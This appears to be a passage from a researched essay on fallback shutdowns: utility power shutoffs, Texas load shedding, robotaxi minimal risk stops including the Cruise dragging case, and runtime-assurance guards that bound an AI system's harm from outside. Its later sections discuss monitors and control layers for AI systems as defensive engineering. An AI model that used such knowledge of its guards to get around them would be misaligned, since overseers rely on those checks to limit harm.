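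The company examined 22 circuits that had repeated shutoffs in 2025, excluding that January's exceptional storms. It estimated that on half of them, stronger equipment would reduce the time winds spend above the shutoff trigger by about 90% or more. It generally raises the trigger only after strengthening an entire section, because one weak stretch can still start a fire. Cheaper measures can work sooner. On one circuit, a new switch and a weather station cut the likely number of customers affected from 1,645 to 65. ALARP would require this kind of improvement even from a utility whose shutoffs are already judged less harmful than the fires they are meant to prevent.

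CBS News' *SoCal Edison says Public Safety Power Shutoffs "could happen more frequently"* (2026) reports that new fire and wind criteria may make Southern California Edison's shutoffs more frequent, longer and wider in 2026. The US Justice Department had sued the company in late 2025 over its alleged part in starting the Eaton Fire, which killed 19 people. A critic can see the new criteria as protection against lawsuits, but the deaths also give the public a reason to want more caution.

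CPUC did impose a firm limit on disconnections for unpaid bills in July 2026. It lowered the forecast temperature above which utilities may not cut off households from 100°F to 90°F, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California restricts utility shutoffs as dangerous heat ripples across state* (2026). A firm limit is easy to justify here because the utility can safely leave the power on and collect the debt later, whereas leaving the power on in fire weather may start a fire that burns down a town.

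### Shedding load as the frequency falls

The second use of outages leaves much less time for a comparison. Alternating current in North America goes through 60 full cycles a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), in step with the turning generators. If demand exceeds supply, the generators supply the difference from their own motion and slow down, so the frequency falls. At first it falls at a rate of about:

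rate of fall = 60 × s / (2 × H)

Here s is the shortage as a share of the running generators' capacity, and H is the number of seconds the energy stored in their motion could supply their full output. If s is 5% and H is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.375 Hz per second. Without help from other plants or a cut in demand, the frequency would drop from 60 to 59.3 Hz in less than two seconds.

Generators disconnect themselves at low frequency to avoid damage. That makes the shortage worse and can cause further plants to disconnect until the grid is dead. Utilities therefore install relays that cut off preselected circuits in steps. In 2021 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, used these steps:

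| Frequency | Total share of demand cut off |
|---|---|
| 59.3 Hz | 5% |
| 58.9 Hz | 15% |
| 58.5 Hz | 25% |

Nobody can check in two seconds who on a circuit uses a ventilator at home, so utilities have to consider such harm when they choose in advance which circuits to cut. They normally spare those that serve hospitals. Under the policy test, the cuts are justified because, over all the occasions when the relays act, cutting off some people should do less harm than letting everyone lose power, even if a particular cut turns out badly.

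When a shortage develops more slowly, operators order utilities to disconnect customers before the frequency falls far enough to trigger automatic disconnections. The operators have minutes instead of seconds, which is still too little time to consider individual cases.

### Texas in February 2021

In February 2021 a severe freeze disabled power plants and gas facilities across Texas. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a presentation by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC), reports that ERCOT had an average of 34,000 megawatts (MW) of generation out of service for more than two days, equal to nearly half of its record winter demand. At the worst point, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off 20,000 MW of demand. FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (2021) calls this the largest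 manually controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power.

Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather* reports that the lowest frequency was 59.3 Hz, almost exactly the level of the first automatic step. Early on 15 February, the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. ERCOT said that nine minutes below that level would have brought down the grid, so the grid was less than five minutes from collapse.

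A collapse would have cut off about 26 million people. The federal report, as quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021), found that some Texans had no power for as long as four days. Even if all 4.5 million people who lost power had been without it for four days, that would have been 18 million person-days. A complete blackout would have passed that total after about 17 hours, and restarting the grid was likely to take much longer. On this measure, the decision to shed load was clearly right.

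The reasons for shedding load do not justify how the outages continued. The Texas health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to cold exposure. Some, such as those in road accidents, would have happened with the power on, so the figure does not measure deaths caused by the outages alone. ERCOT's order lasted 70.5 hours, according to Coleman. Operators had too little time to consider individual households in the first minutes, but that does not explain why the same households were still freezing two days later.

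The outages should have rotated among districts so that each lost power only for a short time. Many utilities could not do this because they had too few circuits available. They had to spare circuits that served critical facilities and keep others powered so that relays could still disconnect them automatically.

A hypothetical utility with 100 equal circuits reserves 25 for the automatic steps and spares 40 that serve hospitals or other critical users, which leaves 35 to rotate. If it has to keep 5 of these off at any time, each is without power for about 3.4 hours a day. At the height of the Texas crisis, the ordered cuts equalled about 29% of record winter demand. If the utility had to keep 29 of its 35 circuits off, each would be without power for almost 20 hours a day. In Texas, homes that shared a circuit with a hospital kept their power while others nearby had none.

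The outages also worsened the electricity shortage they were meant to relieve, because they cut power to facilities that produced and processed gas for power plants. MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages* reports that ERCOT had not expected this, and that many of these facilities were missing from the utilities' lists of critical users. The federal investigators could not determine how much generation was lost as a result.

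### How harm grows with time

PG&E's estimate of deaths is proportional to customer-minutes without power. By that measure, one hour without power for 6,000 customers is as harmful as 60 hours for 100 customers. Rotating the outages would have no benefit, because it spreads the same total of customer-minutes over more people.

Real harm grows unevenly. A house stays warm for a while, food keeps for some hours in a closed refrigerator, and medical equipment may have a battery. If the battery lasts b hours and the harm afterwards grows steadily, the harm to its owner is:

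harm = k × max(0, D − b)

Here D is the length of the outage and k is the harm per hour without a backup. With an 8-hour battery, a 6-hour outage does no harm. A 20-hour outage does 60% of the harm it would do without the battery, and a 72-hour outage does 89%. A battery that makes an overnight fire shutoff tolerable would have helped little in Texas. Rotating outages works for the same reason. A battery may cover several short outages if it has time to recharge between them, but it can't cover one long outage.

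Operators can therefore reduce the harm of a shutoff by giving people a substitute first, and the same is true for AI services that people depend on. During the July shutoff, PG&E's temporary generators allowed a wheelchair user with large animals to stay at home. PG&E estimates that its measures to limit the shutoff spared about 22,800 customers. But a backup only helps people who have it and can use it. Households that can't afford a battery, or that never received a warning, face the full harm as soon as the power goes out.

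### When to restore power

Power may need to stay off after the original danger has passed. PG&E gives a weather all-clear once the wind has dropped, but crews then inspect the lines, because electricity in a damaged wire could start a fire. In July 2026, the all-clears came between 6:47 and 8:38 a.m. the day after the shutoff, and PG&E took an average of 3.6 hours to restore power.

The CPUC requires an explanation for every circuit that takes more than 24 hours to restore. PG&E measures its performance from the all-clear, so a shutoff can meet this test even after customers have spent several windy days without power. The count restarts with each all-clear, so it also leaves out the total time customers go without power during repeated shutoffs. In October 2019, about 400,000 customers whom PG&E had cut off on the 26th were still without power when the next shutoff began on the 29th. CBS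 News' *PG&E eyes another Northern California power shutoff after weekend PSPS* (2026) reported that about 3,000 customers might lose power twice in quick succession.

A better test would compare the harm of another hour without power with the fire risk of restoring it. The harm grows as batteries run out, and the fire risk usually falls as the wind drops. A shutoff that was justified on Wednesday evening may not be justified on Friday, even if the weather still meets the original trigger. In October 2026, PG&E told about 6,300 customers east of San Francisco Bay that it might restore their power on Friday afternoon instead of Sunday, according to KTVU's *PG&E power shutoffs enter day 2*.

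After load shedding, operators need enough spare generation before they reconnect anyone. In homes that have been cold for days, all the heaters come on at once and draw more power than before the outage. If a utility reconnects too many homes at once, the grid's frequency falls again and the utility has to disconnect them a second time.

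## Automated vehicles that stop as their fallback

The main fallback of an automated vehicle is to stop. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, are the first AI systems in wide public use whose fallback has its own technical standards and international rules. They use machine learning to recognise what is on the road, so even their designers can't list every mistake the software might make. Stopping can also cause harm, because another vehicle can hit a car that stops in a fast lane, and a car that stops in a narrow street can hold up a fire engine.

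### The minimal risk condition

J3016, a document from the engineering association SAE International, defines the vocabulary for automated driving, including the levels of automation. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system performs its own fallback, but it drives only in the conditions its designers chose, such as a mapped city in fair weather.

J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The word "minimal" is stronger than this definition, which requires only a reduction in risk. In January 2020, *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, the wording required only that the stop reduce the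 risk. UN regulators now call it a "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate.

The definition also lacks an acceptance criterion, as the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) pointed out. The consortium, an industry group, divided stops into two kinds. A vehicle may leave the traffic lane and park, or it may stop in its path. The consortium preferred parking but listed cases in which stopping in the path is better or is the only option:

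- An axle breaks.
- Several sensors contradict each other, or a swarm of insects covers them all at once.
- Backup power is running out and heavy traffic blocks the way to the roadside.
- A flood or a fallen tree closes the road ahead.

The consortium asked standards bodies to develop criteria for when a vehicle should stop where it is rather than keep trying to park. Such criteria would have to account for both the danger of crossing two lanes with a failing sensor and the danger of standing in one of them. In the meantime, the consortium recommended that vehicles always keep enough sensing, steering and power in reserve for a controlled stop.

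A blog post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that if the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can reach with its remaining abilities, every system that manages to stop has reached it. A poorly designed vehicle with no backup power would meet this definition as easily as a well-designed one. The post therefore separates the "attainable" condition from the "expected" one, which is defined without regard to the driving system's own limits.

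A car whose driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic may be unable to reach the shoulder no matter who is driving, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best it can do. But a working driving system could still get the car to the shoulder, so the expected condition is a stop there, and the system has failed to reach it. That failure may be forgivable, but calling the stop in the lane a minimal risk condition would hide it.

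### Which stop the vehicle can still make

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), numbered ISO 23793-1, classifies the manoeuvres that lead to a stop. It sets detailed requirements and tests for the two simplest:

- In a straight stop (type 1), the vehicle brakes and stays stable. This can work even if the vehicle has lost the ability to follow its lane.
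- In an in-lane stop (type 2), the vehicle also steers to stay in its lane. It must still be able to locate the lane's edges, from painted markings or by other means such as a digital map.

The classification also includes stops on the road shoulder. These are harder because the vehicle has to find a free space and may have to cross other lanes to reach it. The software chooses a manoeuvre based on the state of the vehicle and the traffic, and may switch to another type partway through. The aim is to stop as safely as possible, not as quickly as possible, and the vehicle may break traffic rules to do so.

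The safest places to stop therefore require the most working equipment. A car with a minor fault can reach a lay-by, but one that has lost most of its sensors may have to stop in the fast lane of a motorway. Estimating the fallback's harm from cars that park at the roadside would understate it for the worst faults, just as EPA's estimate for healthy drivers was too low for care-home residents.

If a fault completely disables the driving system, a separate function of the vehicle stops it. This is a basic form of runtime assurance, a design in which a simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller.

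ISO 23793-1 does not cover what triggers a fallback manoeuvre because, according to ISO, too many different events can start one and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal driving automatically. A spurious activation can therefore leave a working car stopped in traffic until someone intervenes.

### What the UN rules require

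On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Such a regulation takes effect in every country in the underlying agreement that has not objected or opted out (United Nations, 2026). The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has legal force only once a country writes it into national law.

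UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also run an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles on the road. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that they must test the driving system with credible methods, such as simulation and track testing.

Manufacturers make their argument in a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, contrasts this with a single bright-line measure of performance. The UN forum's session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), likewise describes the rules as relying more on safety management, the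 safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

If a system relies on a person to take over and that person does not respond, the rules require the vehicle to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Under the guidance, the vehicle is expected to stop fully and apply its parking brake. The examples of possible end states range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space.

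This freedom also affects what regulators learn. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE noted in an April 2026 comment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. The regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop. On this reading, a car that stops on a railway crossing has completed its fallback. Regulators would need other reports, such as crash reports, to find out how often stops endanger people.

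Officials are still working on the details. A status report in GlobalAutoRegs projected that the forum would adopt the guidance in November 2026, and a planning document there covers a second phase of work until 2028. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA called the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

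### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

The best-known case of a harmful fallback happened in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her along.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the collision for a report that Cruise published in January 2024. A camera on the left side of the car recorded the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. It also misjudged where she had been at the moment of impact and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to clear the lane after a side impact.

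The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It stopped again because its software detected that the wheels were turning at different speeds and treated this as a fault in the car, not because it had recognised a person underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have checked before driving on.

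The robotaxi had already stopped, and the dragging injuries came from its later attempt to reach a better place. In 2019, the industry consortium recommended pulling over if a vehicle can still drive. According to the Stanford post, a vehicle should also leave the traffic lane unless the rest of the vehicle or its surroundings prevent this. A person under the car is clearly such an obstacle, but the software can account for her only if it detects her.

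Some invented figures show how an acceptance criterion could have dealt with this. Suppose that standing in the lane until help arrives would cause 0.010 expected casualties, and that pulling over would cause 0.006 if nobody is near the wheels, making it the better fallback by 0.004. If moving the car is certain to badly injure anyone under it, pulling over becomes the worse choice once the chance that someone is there exceeds 0.004, or 1 in 250. After a collision with a pedestrian, the chance is far higher than that unless the car can rule it out. The software can apply this criterion without finding the person, as long as it detects that the car has hit someone whose location is unknown.

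In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. The company estimated that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise made this change after a single case, even though a car that stays still is more likely to block the road.

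Safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the company tried to portray the dragging as an unforeseeable freak event. They accept that cars may hit people in unusual ways, but object to moving a car before finding out where the injured pedestrian is. Their objection is convincing because, although the sequence that threw her in front of the robotaxi was rare, a methodical analysis of what a car should do after hitting a pedestrian would have included the possibility that the person is underneath it. The FAA would probably have counted such a failure as reasonably foreseeable.

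California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation three weeks after the collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found that the company had not clearly told regulators about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards officials. In 2024 the federal road safety agency fined Cruise $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Regulators who judge a fallback by its record depend on the operator to report what happened after the first impact.

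### When many vehicles stop at once

A single stopped robotaxi is usually a nuisance, but one event can stop many vehicles in a fleet because they run the same software and often depend on the same mobile network and remote staff. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In August 2023, a line of Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district. Koopman and Widen cite an explanation that a concert had overloaded the mobile network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped.

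By then the city's emergency services had reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. In many of these cases, a car got in the crews' way without a collision, because it had stopped when it couldn't handle a situation safely. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these cases harmed a person, but each delay put someone outside the car at risk. Eleven of the 74 occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually large number of emergency calls.

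The largest test of this fallback in San Francisco came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo explained in a blog post that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. That Saturday, the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights. They sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and the cars waited in the road.

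A small increase in requests can cause long delays. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, few cars have to wait. At 25, the queue grows by five a minute, so after 40 minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes 10 minutes to answer. Asking for help is a cautious fallback for one car, but in a power failure it made the cars depend on a service that could not keep up with their requests.

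Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer vehicles. It promised a software update that would give cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, along with better emergency procedures and coordination with the city. With the update, cars will request checks less readily, so fewer will stop without need, but a car that misjudges a junction may now enter it without a human check. Whether this reduces harm depends on how often the checks caught real mistakes, and Waymo did not publish that figure in its explanation.

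The comparison with human drivers is also complicated. People drove through the same dark junctions, some dangerously, while a stationary robotaxi doesn't hit anyone. But human drivers don't all stop at once for the same reason, so a city's emergency plans don't have to allow for that happening.

### Waymo's criteria for the absence of unreasonable risk

Car safety standards commonly define safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". In ISO 26262, a standard for failures in vehicle electronics, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral views make it unacceptable in the given context. Each company is left to work out what the phrase means for its own vehicles.

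*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses before it releases new driving software. Some concern performance, such as predicted collisions per million miles compared with human drivers, and others concern process, such as whether engineers have completed every planned safety analysis. A steering committee reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides.

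The sixth criterion, "impeded progress", deals directly with harm from the fallback. It covers improper stops, which are temporary, and strandings, after which someone has to retrieve the car. Waymo compares their predicted rates, for instance their total duration relative to the amount of driving, with targets for four kinds of harm:

- stops near roads where traffic moves fast
- delays to other vehicles
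- trips that a car cannot complete, or after which staff must recover it away from its depot
- the estimated contribution of stops to collisions.

This is a form of policy test because it counts every stop, whether or not the fault behind it was real. A car that brakes for imaginary obstacles would do badly on it even if each stop were gentle. It also includes delay, which the FAA's cap on launch aborts does not.

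The main weakness is that Favarò and colleagues publish no targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Until then, outsiders know that Waymo has an acceptance threshold for strandings but not whether it is strict. Waymo also judges the twelve results together without a formula, and no criterion automatically overrides the others, so a poor result on stops need not block a release.

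A rate also doesn't show whether stops happen together. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and makes 1,000 improper stops of 6 minutes each. That is 6,000 minutes, or 600 per million miles. The rate would be the same if the month's only improper stops were 100 cars standing in one district for an hour on the same evening. Those simultaneous stops could cut off a hospital, which is much worse than the annoyance the scattered ones would cause. Waymo's second target, for delays to other vehicles, could reveal part of this difference, and the company adjusts its targets to the size of the deployment. But the prediction depends on the scenarios behind it, which would have to include a citywide power failure.

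Waymo can also limit such harm by restricting how many miles the fleet drives in each city and introducing new software gradually, so that a mistake affects fewer cars. Under its twelfth criterion, which covers safety in the field, it can suspend some or all of the service when monitoring reveals a new danger. Suspension is a fallback for the whole fleet, and it works best if the cars can still drive themselves off the road.

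### Why a net-risk figure may not be enough

Companies often defend automated vehicles by claiming that they cause less harm overall than human drivers. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept it as necessary but not sufficient.

One of their reasons is statistical. Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. Waymo has since reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers. Deaths are still too rare for firm conclusions, because a fleet exactly as deadly as the national average would cause about 1.7 deaths over that distance and would have an 18% chance of causing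 none. A common-cause failure could also change the record in a single day. Koopman and Widen gave the example of a large power failure that disables traffic signals, more than a year before one happened in San Francisco in 2025. They feared severe crashes, but the San Francisco outage mainly led to blocked roads.

Their second reason is that a lower total can hide harm moved from one group to another. In one hypothetical case, total road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. If 100 people died before, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would die now, 40 of them pedestrians. A fallback can shift harm in the same way. Stopping in the lane protects the passengers and anyone in front of the car, but moves the risk to drivers behind it and to patients waiting for an ambulance.

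Koopman and Widen want the risk analysis of an in-lane stop to include what may happen afterwards, such as a collision with another vehicle or a train, or a delay to emergency services. They describe a robotaxi that turned left in front of a speeding car, predicted a collision and made an emergency stop in that car's lane, where it was hit. Stopping was the wrong response at that point. They also argue that such a crash should count in the safety record even when the other driver was more to blame.

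In their other paper, Koopman and Widen propose to remedy this by defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low net risk is only one. A constraint might require a robotaxi to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine is nearby with its siren on, even if the robotaxi's software detects no risk of a collision. Another might keep robotaxis off a street where one is already stuck. Such rules are simpler than calculating every effect on a city, which Koopman and Widen think vehicle designers lack the resources to do.

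These constraints are firm limits, so they can forbid the less harmful option. A regulator who rejected the fleet in the example because of its pedestrian deaths would be choosing 100 deaths over 50. Koopman and Widen concede that some constraints may reduce the technology's theoretical benefit, or even its net safety. As with filters on containment vents, their position is easier to defend before deployment, when the company can still improve how its cars detect pedestrians, than when the only alternative is to continue with human drivers.

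Waymo's approach overlaps with Koopman and Widen's constraints. Favarò and colleagues also call the choice between overall statistics and judgements of single events a false one, and they assess harm to pedestrians and cyclists separately. For fallbacks, the main disagreement is over who may trade one harm against another. Waymo's process allows the company's own board to accept more strandings in return for fewer collisions. Under Koopman and Widen's constraints, the people a stopped car endangers would have a claim of their own, which good results elsewhere could not cancel.

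A constraint also works only if the software can tell when it applies. A rule to stay still while a person is under the car would have been correct for Cruise's robotaxi, but its software had not recognised that anyone was there. Koopman and Widen note that machine-learning systems find it particularly hard to recognise when they have met something important that was missing from their training.

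## The view that an AI system's harm can be bounded from outside

AI software can miss what matters, as Cruise's did, so some safety engineers conclude that the most important limits on an AI system should not depend on what the system recognises. They argue that engineers can limit the damage a neural network can do without understanding the network. The damage depends on what the system can reach, how fast it acts and how soon something else stops it, and engineers can set and measure all three from outside.

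Suppose that one action can do at most c harm, that the system can take at most r actions an hour, and that something stops it within t hours of a fault. Then:

total harm ≤ c × r × t

A regulator could compare this figure with an acceptance threshold without knowing how the system reasons or how often it fails. Similarly, the FAA uses a conditional measure for launches because nobody knows a new rocket's true failure rate.

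### Why testing is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical software, make the fullest case for this view in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They start from the limits of testing. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about one in two. Airliner systems must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

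Aircraft makers need far less testing because they also know how their software works. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that engineers who are 95% confident that a design has no faults can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as they have tested it. After 10,000 hours of testing, they can operate a small first fleet for 100,000 hours, then use that experience to justify a larger one.

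Machine learning removes this second source of confidence. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network gives good answers on its examples, but nobody can explain in enough detail why it should give good answers on others. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise designers to trust the AI part as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards" that engineers can analyse in the usual way, an approach they call the dependability perspective. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, developers instead try to make the AI itself reliable through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Designers can combine the two.

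In a simple case, an AI system may fly a drone along any path inside a permitted block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system checks the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave that airspace.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) complained that they found no mention of guards or layered protection in any of the company or government safety frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on weaker methods, such as having testers attack the model and then adjusting it, which Bloomfield and Rushby thought "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

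### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance is the usual way to build such a guard. A tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describes the parts:

1. Boundary: designers list the states the system must never enter, such as touching a wall. They then work out a smaller safe region from which the system can always avoid those states. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit it yet, but it is already outside the safe region.
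2. Monitor: sensors measure the system's state, such as its position and speed.
3. Switching condition: this is the trigger. In some designs it is a line that engineers have calculated in advance. In others, a computer keeps simulating what would happen if the backup took over now, and switches while the result is still safe.
4. Backup controller: a simple, verified program brings the system to a state in which it can stay. A car can stop, while an aeroplane has to circle.

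The monitor's design does not depend on how the AI arrives at its commands. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, this means that verifying the monitor gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and engineers don't need to repeat the verification after every update. This matters for AI developers, who may replace a model every few months.

The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and it fails if the real vehicle behaves very differently. Hobbs and colleagues also ask "who checks the checker?" and answer that the guard has to be simple enough to verify. They still want some confidence in the main controller. *Beyond Component Testing*, a 2026 review of how to validate AI agents, similarly calls runtime assurance a necessary layer that cannot replace other evidence.

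A verified guard can also enforce the wrong rule. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident in which software failed to meet its safety requirements. They attribute accidents involving software to the requirements themselves. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic function pushed the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor, a hazard the requirements had not addressed.

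### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the same design to protect human pilots. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out in a tight turn. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

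In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Under the first, the system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. Under the second, it must leave pilots free to fly low and in close formation, and may act only when a collision would otherwise occur. The engineers' paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

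The policy test shows why preventing crashes comes last. The system is active through many hours of normal flight for each real emergency, so even a small harm from each false alarm would add up. The first requirement keeps f, the harm of one fallback, low, and the second keeps down n, the number of spurious activations for each real one. The drawback is that the system has to act very late.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, by AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed the system, reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a controllable aircraft flies into the ground, a type of crash that causes three-quarters of F-16 deaths. AFRL also reports that mid-air collisions, which the system does not cover, account for about 24% of F-16 losses.

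Even counting saves requires judgement, because someone has to decide what the pilot would have done without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves among F-22 fighters, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, counted one.

During development, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, that record alone would give only an even chance of another 1,670 without a failure. Engineers' understanding of how the system works is a stronger reason to trust it.

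These guards do not need to understand the pilot, whose brain is as opaque as any neural network. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of a newer guard, software on a modified F-16 that gradually blends the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, acceleration and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The software is also designed to supervise AI, but a human was flying in these tests.

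### A stopping distance that ignores the network

Suppose an AI system drives a small delivery vehicle. A limiter outside the AI holds the speed to 10 metres per second (36 km/h). When a stop signal comes, a separate circuit takes 0.5 seconds to apply the brakes, which then slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second squared. With v for speed, d for delay and a for braking, the stopping distance is:

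v × d + v² / (2 × a) = 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 15 metres

The network may have steered in any direction, but the vehicle cannot end up more than 15 metres from where it was when the signal came. If nobody is within that distance, it hits nobody while stopping. The result depends only on quantities that engineers can measure on a test track:

| Change to the example | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
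| None | 15 metres |
| Speed limit of 20 metres per second | 50 metres |
| Wet road that halves the braking | 25 metres |
| No limiter, and the network accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the brakes act | 18.6 metres |

The last row shows why the limiter has to be outside the AI. A bound must allow for the worst command the network could give before the brakes take over.

A bound like this makes it easier to check a fallback against a cap on harm than to compare it with not acting. Because the backup is simple, analysts can estimate the fallback's harm without a model of the AI. But the bound gives only the most harm that not acting could do, and treating that as the expected harm would make almost any shutdown look justified. PG&E's ratio has the same weakness if it leaves out the chance of a fire. The 15 metres are also measured from the stop signal, so they offer no protection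 if an unreliable trigger never sends one.

### Guards that have to see

The drone's guard needs only a position, but a car's guard needs data on where other people are. If that data comes from the AI's perception software, the guard will rely on the software's mistakes too. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's plans against the same faulty data would have approved them.

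A simpler guard could brake for any object ahead. Engineers could verify it, but it would brake hard even for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby admit they are torn between crude guards that can be verified and smoother ones that rely on AI.

They prefer to use layers, as nuclear plants do. One system runs the plant, a second brings it back when it drifts towards a limit, and a third shuts it down if that fails. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance, because the second only has to make shutdowns rare. In a car, the middle layer could use AI to change lanes early, so the emergency brake would be needed less often.

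Two layers that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent, and some scenes are hard for every kind of perception software. Changing the surroundings may be easier. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't need sophisticated perception, but it can serve only the places the track reaches.

### Runtime assurance contracts for AI agents

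Researchers are now adapting these ideas to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent that stores information over long periods may stop behaving as it did when its owner approved it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for developers to build checkpoints from which they can restore an agent's memory, and for the organisations that use agents to set thresholds for intervening.

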